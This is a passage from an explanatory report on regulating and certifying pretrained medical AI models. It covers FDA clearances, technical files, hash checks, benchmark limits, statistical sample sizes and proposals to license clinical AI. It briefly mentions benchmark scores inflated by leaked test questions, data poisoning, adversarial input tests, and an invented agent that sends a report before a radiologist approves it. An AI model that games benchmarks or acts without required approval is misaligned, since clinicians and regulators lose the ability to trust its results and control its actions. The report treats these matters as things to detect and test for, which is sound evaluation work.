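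The company also reports consistent results across sexes, ages, sites and scanner makers, but the test was too small to establish that firmly. It included 77 scans with acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and 16% of the scans in the test came from Canon machines. If the cases were spread evenly across scanner makers, about 12 of the 77 came from a Canon. Even if the software's true sensitivity on Canon scans were only 80%, it would find all 12 about 7% of the time. A certifier who had tested the base model on thousands of Canon scans could add useful evidence, provided the finding still held after fine-tuning.

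The words "foundation model" do not appear in a2z's summary. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) infers that the product is probably a broad model inside a "constrained shell" of narrow claims and limited outputs. In Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025), a co-founder describes setting out to build a generalist system, which fits that inference, but neither source proves it. The FDA evidently did not need to settle the question publicly to clear the device.

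The change control plan that the FDA cleared with the product goes further by letting a2z alter, within set limits, the training data, parts of the network and even the method of setting the starting weights. These changes need no new application as long as the new version passes the same thresholds on scans not used in training, with results broken down by subgroup.

### UpDoc and the question of generative AI

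UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 (K253281), and in June 2026 the company announced it as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. The law firm McGuireWoods attributes that description to UpDoc. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. A government spokesperson told the publication that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reached the same conclusion, more cautiously.

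Aidoc's and a2z's products do not contradict this, because they sort scans into categories rather than generate new content. UpDoc is harder to explain. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or connected meter, and the software calculates insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and describes software documentation and usability studies instead. UpDoc may later add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data under its change control plan, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

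That summary doesn't mention a language model, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". The evidence that UpDoc uses one comes from the company's announcement and a patent. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* concludes from these that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed clinical algorithm sets the dose.

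The FDA's definition probably resolves the conflict. In 2024 the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" to mean one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If fixed rules produce UpDoc's insulin instructions, the agency can clear a product that contains a language model and still say that it has authorised no generative AI-enabled device. This is an inference from the definition, not an FDA statement about UpDoc. One could dispute where the definition draws the line, because if the language model records a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150, the fixed rules will calculate a dose from the wrong number.

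Whichever label is right, UpDoc's clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would accept a language model that chooses the dose, because the company kept that decision out of the model.

### A certificate limited to named tasks

A certificate could be narrowed in the same way. The certifier would name one version of the weights, the tasks and types of scan tested, the adaptations under which the results might still hold, and the checks that each device maker must repeat. The a2z change control plan has a similar structure, with permitted changes and a fixed retest, although it governs one company's product rather than work by unrelated developers.

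For the university's model, such a certificate might cover the detection of visible abnormalities on adult chest CT scans taken without contrast dye. It might allow device makers to train a new final layer but not to alter or compress the weights beneath it, and require a short repeat of the scanner and subgroup tests. The four organisations would get very different amounts of use from it:

- **Company A** (lung nodules) benefits most, if it can work with frozen weights. It could rely on much of the scanner testing and spend its money on proving that it finds nodules. If it needs to retrain every layer to get acceptable accuracy, only the history of the weights carries over.
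- **Company B** (blood clots) has a difficulty with its scans. Radiologists usually look for clots in the lung with contrast dye in the blood vessels, which changes the image, so the certifier would have to test those scans as well.
- **Company C** (five-year cancer risk) predicts something that nobody can see on the scan. It needs patients whose outcomes are known and a check of calibration, and a certificate for detecting visible abnormalities offers little towards either.
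- **The hospital** (draft reports) probably has to join the image model to a language model, whose weights the certificate does not cover. It would learn the history of the image model and not much else.

The arrangement might not pay for itself. In the invented example used earlier, the common tests cost $200,000 and running the scheme costs $100,000. If we guess that Company A can reuse 80% of the results, Company B 40%, and Company C and the hospital 10% each, together they avoid $280,000 of testing, which is $20,000 less than the total cost. A second company like A would avoid another $160,000, for a net saving of $140,000. A narrow certificate therefore suits a base model with several similar products better than one whose users all do different things.

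Naming tasks also creates a legal risk for the developer. A certificate "for detecting lung nodules" could look like a statement of medical purpose, which might make the university a device manufacturer. Google wrote its MedGemma licence to prevent that outcome. The FDA's proposed confidential file on foundation models would avoid giving the model an approved purpose, because submitting one would not authorise the model for any device use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A certifier could try something similar by publishing how the model performed on nodule scans without recommending it for finding nodules, though the university's lawyers may still see a risk.

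## The technical file: provenance, documentation and file integrity

The findings most certain to survive fine-tuning are facts about a model's past, such as which file a device maker started from and which scans the developer trained it on. A certifier would gather these in a technical file, the documents that a reviewer reads alongside the test results. For the university's chest-CT model, the file might look like this:

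| Item | What a reviewer could detect | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, with a digital fingerprint of each file | Company A built on a different file from the one the certifier examined | Whether the file is any good |
| Parent models | The university started from a model with a known fault or a restrictive licence | Faults that nobody has reported |
| Training data by hospital, scanner, age and sex | Few scans from one manufacturer's machines, or a public test set among the training data | Whether the breakdown is accurate |
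| Training method and settings | Results that another team cannot reproduce | Why the model makes a particular error |
| Preparation of the scans | Company A feeds in scans in a different form | How much accuracy the difference costs |
| Results for each group of patients | Weaker performance for women | Whether the gap persists after fine-tuning |
| Known faults | A fault that matters for Company A's product | Faults that come to light after the developer stops updating the list |

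The developer would write most of the technical file. A reviewer can spot gaps and contradictions by reading it, but usually needs the data or the model to catch a false statement.

### Pretrained weights as SOUP

Device makers already keep a much thinner file on SOUP, the category into which downloaded weights fall under IEC 62304. Where a software failure could injure someone, the device maker has to:

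- record the component's name, supplier and exact version;
- specify what the component must do, how well it must do it, and what hardware and software it needs;
- consider how its failure could cause harm, and check the supplier's published list of known bugs;
- plan how to assess updates and fixes.

These duties work well for a library that unpacks compressed image files, because Company A can state what the library must do, test it and read the bug list. They are a poor fit for the university's weights. "Represent chest scans in a useful way" is too vague a requirement to test, and the bug list may be empty only because nobody has looked for poor results on one manufacturer's scans.

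St John Lynch and colleagues call pretrained models "a special kind of SOUP". They object that current standards require no more control over such a model than over a programming tool, even though the model may carry biases and errors from its training data and gives attackers more ways into the device.

One of their examples is TELL 2.0, software that uses reading, writing and recall tasks to help assess cognitive decline. Its developers built it on RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and trained it in Spanish. The same technology is to be the basis of a memory test in English. The researchers warn of a foreseeable risk that accents, slang and specialist terms will produce wrong results for some groups of patients, but they do not measure how often this happens. A SOUP record would contain RoBERTa's name and version, which would not help find this problem. In another example, a Swedish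 team downloaded a language model that others had adapted to clinical notes and used it to find adverse drug events in patient records. The team still had to label more data and fine-tune the model to reach an F1 score of about 0.8 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real events found with the share of alerts that were correct.

The Boston quiz is weaker support for their case than it looks. More respondents called a pretrained model an "AI component" (43%) than SOUP, and another 14% chose "integrated software item". But a downloaded model can be all three at once, so someone who picked "AI component" may have understood the matter. We also can't tell from the results whether the people who used pretrained models were the ones who gave the SOUP answer.

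As a remedy, the researchers offer a checklist of about 50 entries for device makers and regulators. It covers the model's structure, training data, privacy, security, robustness and performance, and the question of how much documentation the supplier has provided recurs throughout. They want the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 62304, to issue the checklist as a technical report, a form of guidance that ranks below a standard. They do not report trying it on a real model. The main difficulty is that Company A would have to answer questions whose answers only the university knows.

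### The international regulators' draft

National regulators coordinate their approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft N93, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), addresses third-party pretrained models in a few paragraphs. Officials from the FDA and its British counterpart chair the working group responsible for the draft, according to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page.

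The draft keeps the SOUP approach and adds questions about the supplier. Under the draft, Company A should look into the university's credibility, where the model came from, its version history, how often it changes and how long the university will support it. The company should also document known limitations and biases, judge how any missing information could affect safety, add safeguards such as human oversight, and tell regulators and users that the device contains such a model. A model trained only on chest scans would presumably be covered, because the passage that names "general-purpose" models also covers off-the-shelf and foundation models.

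IMDRF addresses all of this to device makers. The draft, dated 7 April 2026, is neither regulation nor guidance, and it does not oblige the university to answer Company A's questions. It gives device makers a credible list of questions to put to suppliers. A supplier who refuses to answer may lose customers, though that risk puts more pressure on a company selling a model than on a university giving one away.

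### China's standard for pretrained models

China's regulator, the State Drug Administration, has gone further and written requirements for the model itself. Its standard YY/T 1833.5-2024, *Artificial intelligence medical device* (2024), came out on 29 September 2024 and took effect on 15 October 2025. It is the fifth of eight planned parts, and earlier parts cover terminology, datasets, data labelling and traceability.

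The standard applies to pretrained models used in AI medical devices, whether they come from the device maker, another supplier or an online service. Its introduction says that device makers often do not fully understand how such models work or how their developers controlled quality, which creates unpredictable risks for the finished product. It also states that a pretrained model is not itself a medical device. The standard does not regulate how developers build their models, because the drafters did not want to limit innovation. An evaluator judges one version of a model at one point in time, and if the model later changes, the usual rules on changes to medical devices apply.

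The main text sets out what the model's documentation must contain, which qualities the model should have and how to evaluate them. An appendix gives a worked example of a model description. St John Lynch and colleagues checked their list against the standard and adopted some of its guidance, so their comments show much of what it asks for, though they mix in points of their own. According to these comments, the documentation should describe:

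- the version and structure of the model, including any differences from a publicly available design;
- the type, amount, source and quality of the training data, the equipment that produced medical data, and the method used to generate any simulated data;
- the labelling of the data and the protection of patients' privacy;
- the original training task, the settings, and the results on training, validation and test data;
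- the tasks and kinds of data the model suits, the hardware it needs, and the data required to fine-tune it.

For a proprietary design, the developer must supply a detailed mathematical or structural description, which is much more than the name, supplier and version number in a SOUP record. The evaluator receives the model and the documents, checks that the description is complete and accurate, and then tests the qualities in this table.

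| Quality | What the developer declares | How an evaluator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trainability | The model improves with further training | Train it with the developer's examples and settings, and plot the error |
| Transferability | Expected performance after fine-tuning for a medical task | Fine-tune it and measure performance on that task |
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same result, or text with the same meaning | Run identical cases again |
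| Robustness | Correct results on noisy or unfamiliar data | Test it across different tasks, settings and data formats |
| Generalisation | Performance on cases unlike the training data | Test it on cases absent from the training data |
| Efficiency and scalability | The computing power it needs | Change the hardware and record speed and performance |
| Resistance to attack (encouraged) | The kinds of manipulated input it withstands | Make small hostile changes to the inputs |
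| Privacy | Safeguards against leaking training data | Review the safeguards |

Company A would care most about the transferability test, because it evaluates the model after fine-tuning. But the evaluator uses the developer's examples and settings, and Company A's scans and methods will differ.

Most of these tests compare the model with its developer's claims. This avoids much of the intended-use objection, because an evaluator can check a claim without deciding which disease the model is for. But it also gives developers an advantage if they claim less. One test in the Dundalk checklist requires a model to reach its claimed baseline even on unusual or difficult samples. A developer who claimed 80% accuracy would pass it more easily than one who claimed 95%, even if the second model were better. Device makers would therefore have to read the claims as well as the result.

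The standard is voluntary (the "T" in its number marks a recommended standard), and a good result does not give permission to sell anything. According to its introduction, it is intended as a basis for device makers to choose models and for laboratories to test them. Device makers may still have reason to follow it, because the regulator's device evaluation centre and the national testing institute helped to write it, along with universities and companies including Huawei and Philips.

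In *Interpretation of the Sectoral Standard Artificial Intelligence Medical Device* (Medical Journal of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 2025), Luo, Mao and Meng call the standard a milestone and hope it will lead companies to choose models more carefully and use fewer poor ones. Mao and Meng were among the standard's main drafters, so their view is informed but not independent. There is little public evidence so far of how companies use the standard, or of any model failing an evaluation under it.

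### Checking a downloaded file

Company A can rely on a technical file only if it has the model that the file describes. Engineers check this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash, and changing one weight among billions produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

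A check of the university's model could go as follows:

1. The certifier computes the hash of every file it tests and lists the hashes in the certificate.
2. It signs the certificate digitally, using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
3. Company A obtains the public key from the certifier, not from the page where it downloads the weights. Someone able to replace the weights on that page could replace a key or a hash posted beside them.
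4. Company A verifies the signature, computes the hashes of its downloaded files and compares them with the certificate.
5. After fine-tuning, Company A computes the hash of the new weights and records both hashes together, so that an inspector can link the device to its base model.

If the hashes match at step 4, Company A has the files that the certifier examined. If they do not, someone may have tampered with the download, but the download may also have been incomplete, or the university may have posted a new version. Converting a file to another format can also change its hash while leaving every weight the same.

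A matching hash does not show that the model is safe. If the model reads one manufacturer's scans badly, or someone corrupted its training data before release, the certifier's copy and Company A's copy both have the fault, and their hashes still match. The signature shows only who vouched for the file, and only as long as nobody has stolen the key and the signature method remains secure.

A certifier should also hash the code and settings that prepare scans for the model. CT scanners measure density on a scale where air is about −1,000 and water is 0, and software usually replaces values outside a chosen range with the nearest limit before the model receives the scan. Suppose the university kept values from −1,000 to 400, but Company A's code keeps only −160 to 240, a range suited to soft tissue. A faint lung nodule at −600 and the healthy lung around it at −850 would both become −160, so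 the model couldn't tell them apart. Company A's weights would still match the certificate, but the hashes of the preparation code and settings would let a reviewer notice the change.

With a hosted model, Company A has no file to check, so it would have to trust the developer's statement of which version produced each output.

### Records of parent models and training data

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the file was made, so a certifier also needs a lineage record, which links each version of a model to the one before it. The university might have started from a public image model, trained it on scans from nine hospitals and released the result. Company A then fine-tuned that release on 8,000 scans and rounded the weights to fit a smaller computer. For each step, the record would list the hash of the starting weights, the data, the program used for training and the hash of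 the resulting weights.

If one of the nine hospitals later discovered that it had supplied 2,000 corrupted scans, the university could use the record to look up which of its releases used them, and Company A could check whether its detector descends from one of those releases. A record of a model's parents could also reveal a licence problem, because some licences, such as Google's for MedGemma, apply to everything that users derive from the model.

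IMDRF recommends similar records for the data behind a device, covering where the data came from, how it was processed and where it went, so that the device maker can trace an error to its cause. It suggests labelling synthetic data as synthetic when it is generated. It also warns that a device maker may mistake deliberate data poisoning for a natural decline in performance. A good record would at least give investigators a place to start. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) sets out a framework for managing the data used to train, test or validate a model that is part of a medical device. It is less clear how far that framework would apply to a university's training data, which may have been collected before anyone planned a device.

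These records depend on honest entries. By hashing a list of training scans, the university can prove that the list has not changed since, but not that it trained on exactly those scans. A certifier could retrain the model from the listed data and compare the results, though this might cost nearly as much as the original project. The two models' hashes would probably differ even if the list were accurate, because large training runs on ordinary hardware rarely produce exactly the same weights twice. A cheaper check would be to inspect the training logs and saved intermediate versions, and to repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether the outcome is similar.

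Privacy is another limit. IMDRF notes that device makers need to keep data to investigate harm but must balance this against privacy obligations. If a hospital has to delete its scans, the lineage record will still contain their hashes, but nobody will be able to examine the scans.

### Model cards and the American disclosure rule

Developers usually publish a much shorter document, the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a standard summary of what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. St John Lynch and colleagues note that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices includes model cards in an appendix, but that European standards do not require them.

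A card is a good starting point but a poor basis for certification by itself. Even a true statement in an unchecked card can mislead. The university could truthfully write that it trained its model on "scans from nine hospitals" even if one hospital supplied 90% of them. A reviewer would want the number of scans from each hospital, and preferably from each type of scanner. Developers cannot fill some gaps, since the largest public imaging datasets often do not record patients' age, sex or race. Developers may also refuse to publish details they regard as trade secrets, a problem that the FDA's proposed confidential file tries to address.

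For about two years, the United States required disclosures of this kind for some hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record systems, and hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in certain Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a certified system that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about it. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data, performance and maintenance plans, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to identify and manage the tool's risks.

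ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025 as part of a broader rule, HTI-5, and issued the final version on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC retreated from much of the overhaul it had planned. But the final rule still removes the 31 disclosures and the risk-management duty, as Nonalgorithmic explains. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's auditor.

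The rule covered tools that came with certified record systems, not base models themselves, so a vendor that built a tool on the university's weights could pass on only what it knew about the university's training data. The dispute over dropping the rule is still relevant to any plan for a compulsory technical file.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents its changes as removing burdensome and unnecessary requirements so that developers have more time for what hospitals need. Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, argued against the proposal in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. He reports that officials justified it partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, and he thinks they misjudged who the documentation is for. A doctor treating a patient may never open it, but the hospital's purchasing,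 compliance and quality staff need it to compare products. Without a common minimum, each hospital has to devise its own questions for every tool.

Craige adds that FDA review does not fill the gap, because many hospital tools fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. He also cites a 2025 analysis that found most public summaries of 510(k) clearances lacked details of study design, sample size and patient demographics. His account of who needs the disclosures is convincing, but he offers no evidence that hospitals used them to choose better software. Anyone proposing a compulsory technical file should expect to be asked for such evidence.

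He also suggests that developers could improve the disclosures by publishing them in machine-readable form, with a separate entry for each version, which would suit base models. If the entries included hashes, a hospital's system could automatically check whether a certifier had examined the base model behind its nodule detector, and warn staff if the certifier later reported a fault in that model.

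## Tests of clinical performance and proposals to license models like clinicians

A technical file can show where the university's chest-CT weights came from, but not how well a device built on them finds disease. Measuring that requires running the model on cases with known answers. Testers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule that anyone can reuse. Benchmarks cost little to run and let a certifier compare many models on the same cases. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper would use them for the first stage of testing. According to Innolitics, the paper also warns that public benchmarks suffer from leaked test cases, scores near the maximum and unrepresentative data.

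### Limits of benchmarks

When test questions leak into a model's training data, its score rises although it is no better at medicine. For example, a model that would answer 70% of new questions correctly would score 79% if 30% of the test questions were in its training data and it got all of those right (30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%). A certifier with a pass mark of 75% would wrongly approve it.

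Outsiders cannot easily measure leakage because few developers publish their training data. Researchers can, however, alter the questions and check whether models still answer them correctly. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, did this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors must pass. Sixteen language models had a median score of 86%. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and used a program to alter them over up to five rounds, for example by adding an irrelevant story, extra wrong options or a physiologically impossible detail. After these changes, 94% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%.

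The researchers suggest that high benchmark scores may reflect superficial memorisation. Their experiment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model could also be easy to mislead on questions that were not in its training data. A doctor would not see a 94% error rate, because the program kept changing its approach until the model failed or the rounds ran out. In a milder test, the researchers only told the models that more than one option might be correct. The median score fell to 80% and four models stayed above 90%, but three others fell by more than 35%. One of the three was MedGemma, which outside developers are already building into medical software.

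Another problem is that a benchmark can barely rank the best models once they get nearly everything right. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a talk by a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards (Sherman, 2026), notes that the company OpenEvidence reports a score of 100% for its clinical question-answering tool on USMLE-style questions. On a 200-question test, a model with a 2% error rate gets about 4 questions wrong and a model with a 4% error rate about 8. Luck could easily produce that gap, even though the second model would make twice as many mistakes with patients.

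Harder benchmarks help distinguish between models for a while. HealthBench consists of open-ended health conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for grading the answers. On the 192 cases that Pan and colleagues used, the best model scored only 42%, so there was plenty of room to tell models apart. But the six best models were still fragile. When the researchers altered cases in which a model had met a criterion, the model then violated that criterion more than 70% of the time. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a related problem with tests that combine images and text. Models with similar leaderboard scores behaved very differently once researchers removed an image or changed the answer format.

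A benchmark may also contain the wrong patients. The clearest figures again come from pathology, where *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the tests by de Jong and colleagues could identify the source hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the way nine of the ten models represented a tissue sample. If a benchmark draws its samples from the same hospitals as the training data, such a model can score well partly by recognising the hospital, and will do worse elsewhere. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that developers had tested only 9.8% of them on data from outside sites. They found no robustness tests for 31.4%.

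### Writing a specification before the test

Xian and colleagues think testers should begin with the task rather than with whatever benchmark is available. Before testing, the developer would write a "robustness specification", a list of conditions that are likely to occur in real use and that the model must be able to handle. Each item should be specific enough to turn into a few measurable tests.

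*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* contrasts this with the usual method in machine learning research, which is to look for the smallest change to an input that makes a model fail. That method can yield mathematical guarantees, but the changes it finds may never occur in a clinic. A random string of characters in a patient's notes matters less than a misspelled drug name. The paper also warns that test data often lack the structure and gaps of routine records.

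One of their examples, an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, resembles the hospital's report-drafting tool in the chest-CT case. The left column of this table lists some of the conditions in their specification, and the right column gives a way a tester might check each one.

| Condition in the specification | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Scans from the four leading makers of MRI scanners | Compare error rates between makers |
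| Common image faults, with permission to decline if quality is too low | Add motion blur in steps and record when the tool errs or declines |
| Up to 15 turns of conversation, comparing up to five images | Ask for the same comparison at the second turn and at the fifteenth |
| The order in which signs of disease appear | Swap the dates of two scans and see whether "growing" becomes "shrinking" |
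| Rephrased and misspelled requests | Ask for the same report in ten different ways |
| Off-topic requests and images that are not MRI scans | Submit a photograph and see whether the tool writes a report on it |

A hospital with scanners from a fifth maker would know that the specification did not cover them. This is an advantage over a single benchmark score, which does not show the conditions under which the model was tested.

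The example still lacks a pass mark. It describes the assistant as "extensively tested" under these conditions but doesn't specify the number of cases or an acceptable error rate. It also needs a limit on refusals, since a tool that declined every difficult scan would meet several of the conditions but be useless. A regulator could ask the developer to set these numbers before testing starts, so that nobody can choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

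For base weights, a certifier could write the part of the specification that all four users of the university's model share, such as scanner makers, radiation doses and image faults, but it could not assume that the results would hold after fine-tuning. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 40 kinds of disturbance to medical images and compared five ways of fine-tuning models that outline structures in scans. The choice of fine-tuning method affected robustness more than anything else. Performance degraded almost twice as much with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, as with full fine-tuning. Company A might choose LoRA because it changes so little of the certified model, and end up with a less robust detector.

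### How many cases are enough

Suppose that a specification requires a serious failure, such as reporting a tumour in the wrong lung, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The tester runs the model on n independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

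Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clean cases. The number rises if the tester allows for a failure or two:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
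|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Allowing one failure may be worth the extra test cases. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases, and a test that allows no failures would then reject it. With about 4,750 cases and one failure allowed, its chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%.

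Subgroups make the numbers much worse. Here is what 3,000 clean cases would prove about progressively smaller groups, if we assume a plausible mix of patients:

| Group | Cases in the test | Highest failure rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Women | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Women under 50 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Women under 50 scanned on one maker's machines | 30 | 1 in 10 |

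The overall claim is true but almost useless for a young woman in a hospital that uses that maker's scanners. To support the same 1-in-1,000 claim for every combination of two sexes, four age bands and three scanner makers, a tester would need 3,000 cases in each of 24 groups, or 72,000 in all. Even then, each of the 24 claims would have a 5% risk of error. To limit the risk that any of them is wrong to 5%, the tester would need about 6,200 cases per group, or 148,000 in all.

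The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and medical cases often aren't. Scans from one hospital share machines, staff and local habits. If 3,000 scans come from ten hospitals, 300 from each, and failures within a hospital have a correlation of only 0.01, the test carries about as much information as 750 independent scans. The bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. Asking a language model each of 300 questions in ten wordings does not produce 3,000 independent cases either.

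Only cases in which the failure could occur should count, so a test for missed nodules should count only scans that have nodules. If one scan in 50 shows the finding, a tester who collected scans at random would need about 150,000 to obtain 3,000 with the finding. In practice, testers select extra positive cases, which is cheaper but makes the test set less like the patients the model will be used on.

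These figures apply to rare and serious errors. Company A needs far fewer than 3,000 nodules to estimate its detector's ordinary sensitivity. If the true figure is around 95%, about 460 scans with nodules are enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. Pooling helps with the rare errors, because a certifier that tested the university's model once on tens of thousands of scans could examine small groups that no single device maker could afford to examine. How much of that evidence Company A could use would again depend on how it adapted the weights.

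### Three proposals to license AI

A nodule detector takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a tester can at least describe the cases to sample. This is harder for a general medical chatbot, which may receive almost any question. Several groups of doctors and policy researchers have therefore suggested licensing such models like human clinicians, who aren't tested on every patient they might meet either.

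Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues wrote their version of the licensing proposal, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025), while Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act, a bill that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. They argue that device review suits narrow tools but is less suited to a single model that can work across many fields of medicine. Under their alternative, as summarised by Dattani (2025) in *From Software to Practitioner*, the developer would apply for a "core license" for the base model, listing the competencies relevant to its intended scope. The model would first have to pass technical tests and then complete an "AI residency", a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinical setting.

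The rest of the scheme parallels the career of a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, as a comparison published by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, shows. The licence would specify which functions the model may perform, for which patients and under how much supervision. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to switch on, much as it decides which procedures a new surgeon may perform. A board would retest the model every year and could put it on probation, demand a fix or revoke its licence.

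Patel and Blumenthal (JAMA Health Forum, March 2026) are less definite about institutions. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that they want generative AI to take traditional certification examinations, work under expert clinicians and undergo periodic recertification. They call this "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" and do not propose copying physician certification exactly. Patel is a senior regulatory director at Google, whose models such a system would examine.

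*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, JAMA, 2026) proposes the most concrete test, for systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that a model would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. In a rural clinic, the licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence would expire after a year or two.

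| | Bressman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they would approve | A base model for listed functions | A generative AI tool for clinical use | An autonomous system for a defined scope in a particular setting |
| Examination | Technical tests for each competency | Traditional certification exams | Median human score or better on the USMLE and relevant specialty exams |
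| Supervised stage | "Residency" in accredited centres | Practice under expert clinicians | A set number of reviewed cases where the system will work |
| Legal form | A new licence, with the FDA possibly keeping its role before sale | Oversight, by the FDA or a new public–private board | A federal licence that Congress would create |

The first and third proposals conflict over whether to license pretrained weights. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model. Bergman told Penn LDI that reviewing models is the wrong level for autonomous clinical AI, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The evidence on fine-tuning supports Bergman's view. If the university's weights received a core licence, Companies A, B and C would then alter the licensed weights. To apply for the licence, the university would also have to name medical functions, which could make it a device manufacturer.

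In a sympathetic but noncommittal editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the first proposal "a clever thought experiment". They expect some central regulation will still be necessary, because someone has to assess each model's potential for harm before it is used with patients. They also doubt whether medical boards could easily acquire the necessary expertise.

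ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for American states, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) proposes separate licences for informational and autonomous systems, with risk tiers that depend on the patient's condition. Washington State's medical commission, by contrast, is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence, according to Sherman. Utah's AI office has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the renewals in the first phase. The medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the arrangement, but the state declined.

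### The FDA's ten elements and five methods

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" that is "inspired, at a high level" by the credentialing of clinicians (quoted in Eglovitch). This approach would still lead to an ordinary device authorisation for an intended use, rather than a licence.

Testing would begin with benchmarks run on the finished device. Innolitics lists ten elements, and each device maker would use those that suit its product. The right column gives an invented example of a failure that each element should expose in a tool like the hospital's, which drafts reports on chest CT scans.

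| Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising and escalating emergencies | Drafts a routine report on a collapsed lung and raises no alert |
| Staying within scope | Interprets a knee scan, or refuses ordinary chest scans |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Describes a doubtful shadow as a definite tumour |
| Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | Recommends follow-up from an outdated guideline |
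| Gathering and analysing information | Settles on pneumonia without considering other causes |
| Quantities and measurements | Reports a 6 mm nodule as 6 cm |
| Communication | Words a finding so vaguely that the treating doctor overlooks it |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Gives different findings for the same scan on two runs |
| Performance in subgroups | Misses more disease in women |
| Conduct of agents (systems that carry out several steps by themselves) | Sends the report before the radiologist has approved it |

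Several of these go well beyond a medical exam, where examiners don't ask a doctor the same question ten times to see whether the answer changes.

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not reveal how a device performs in real clinical use, so a second stage, "clinical confirmation", would follow. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of exposure to patients:

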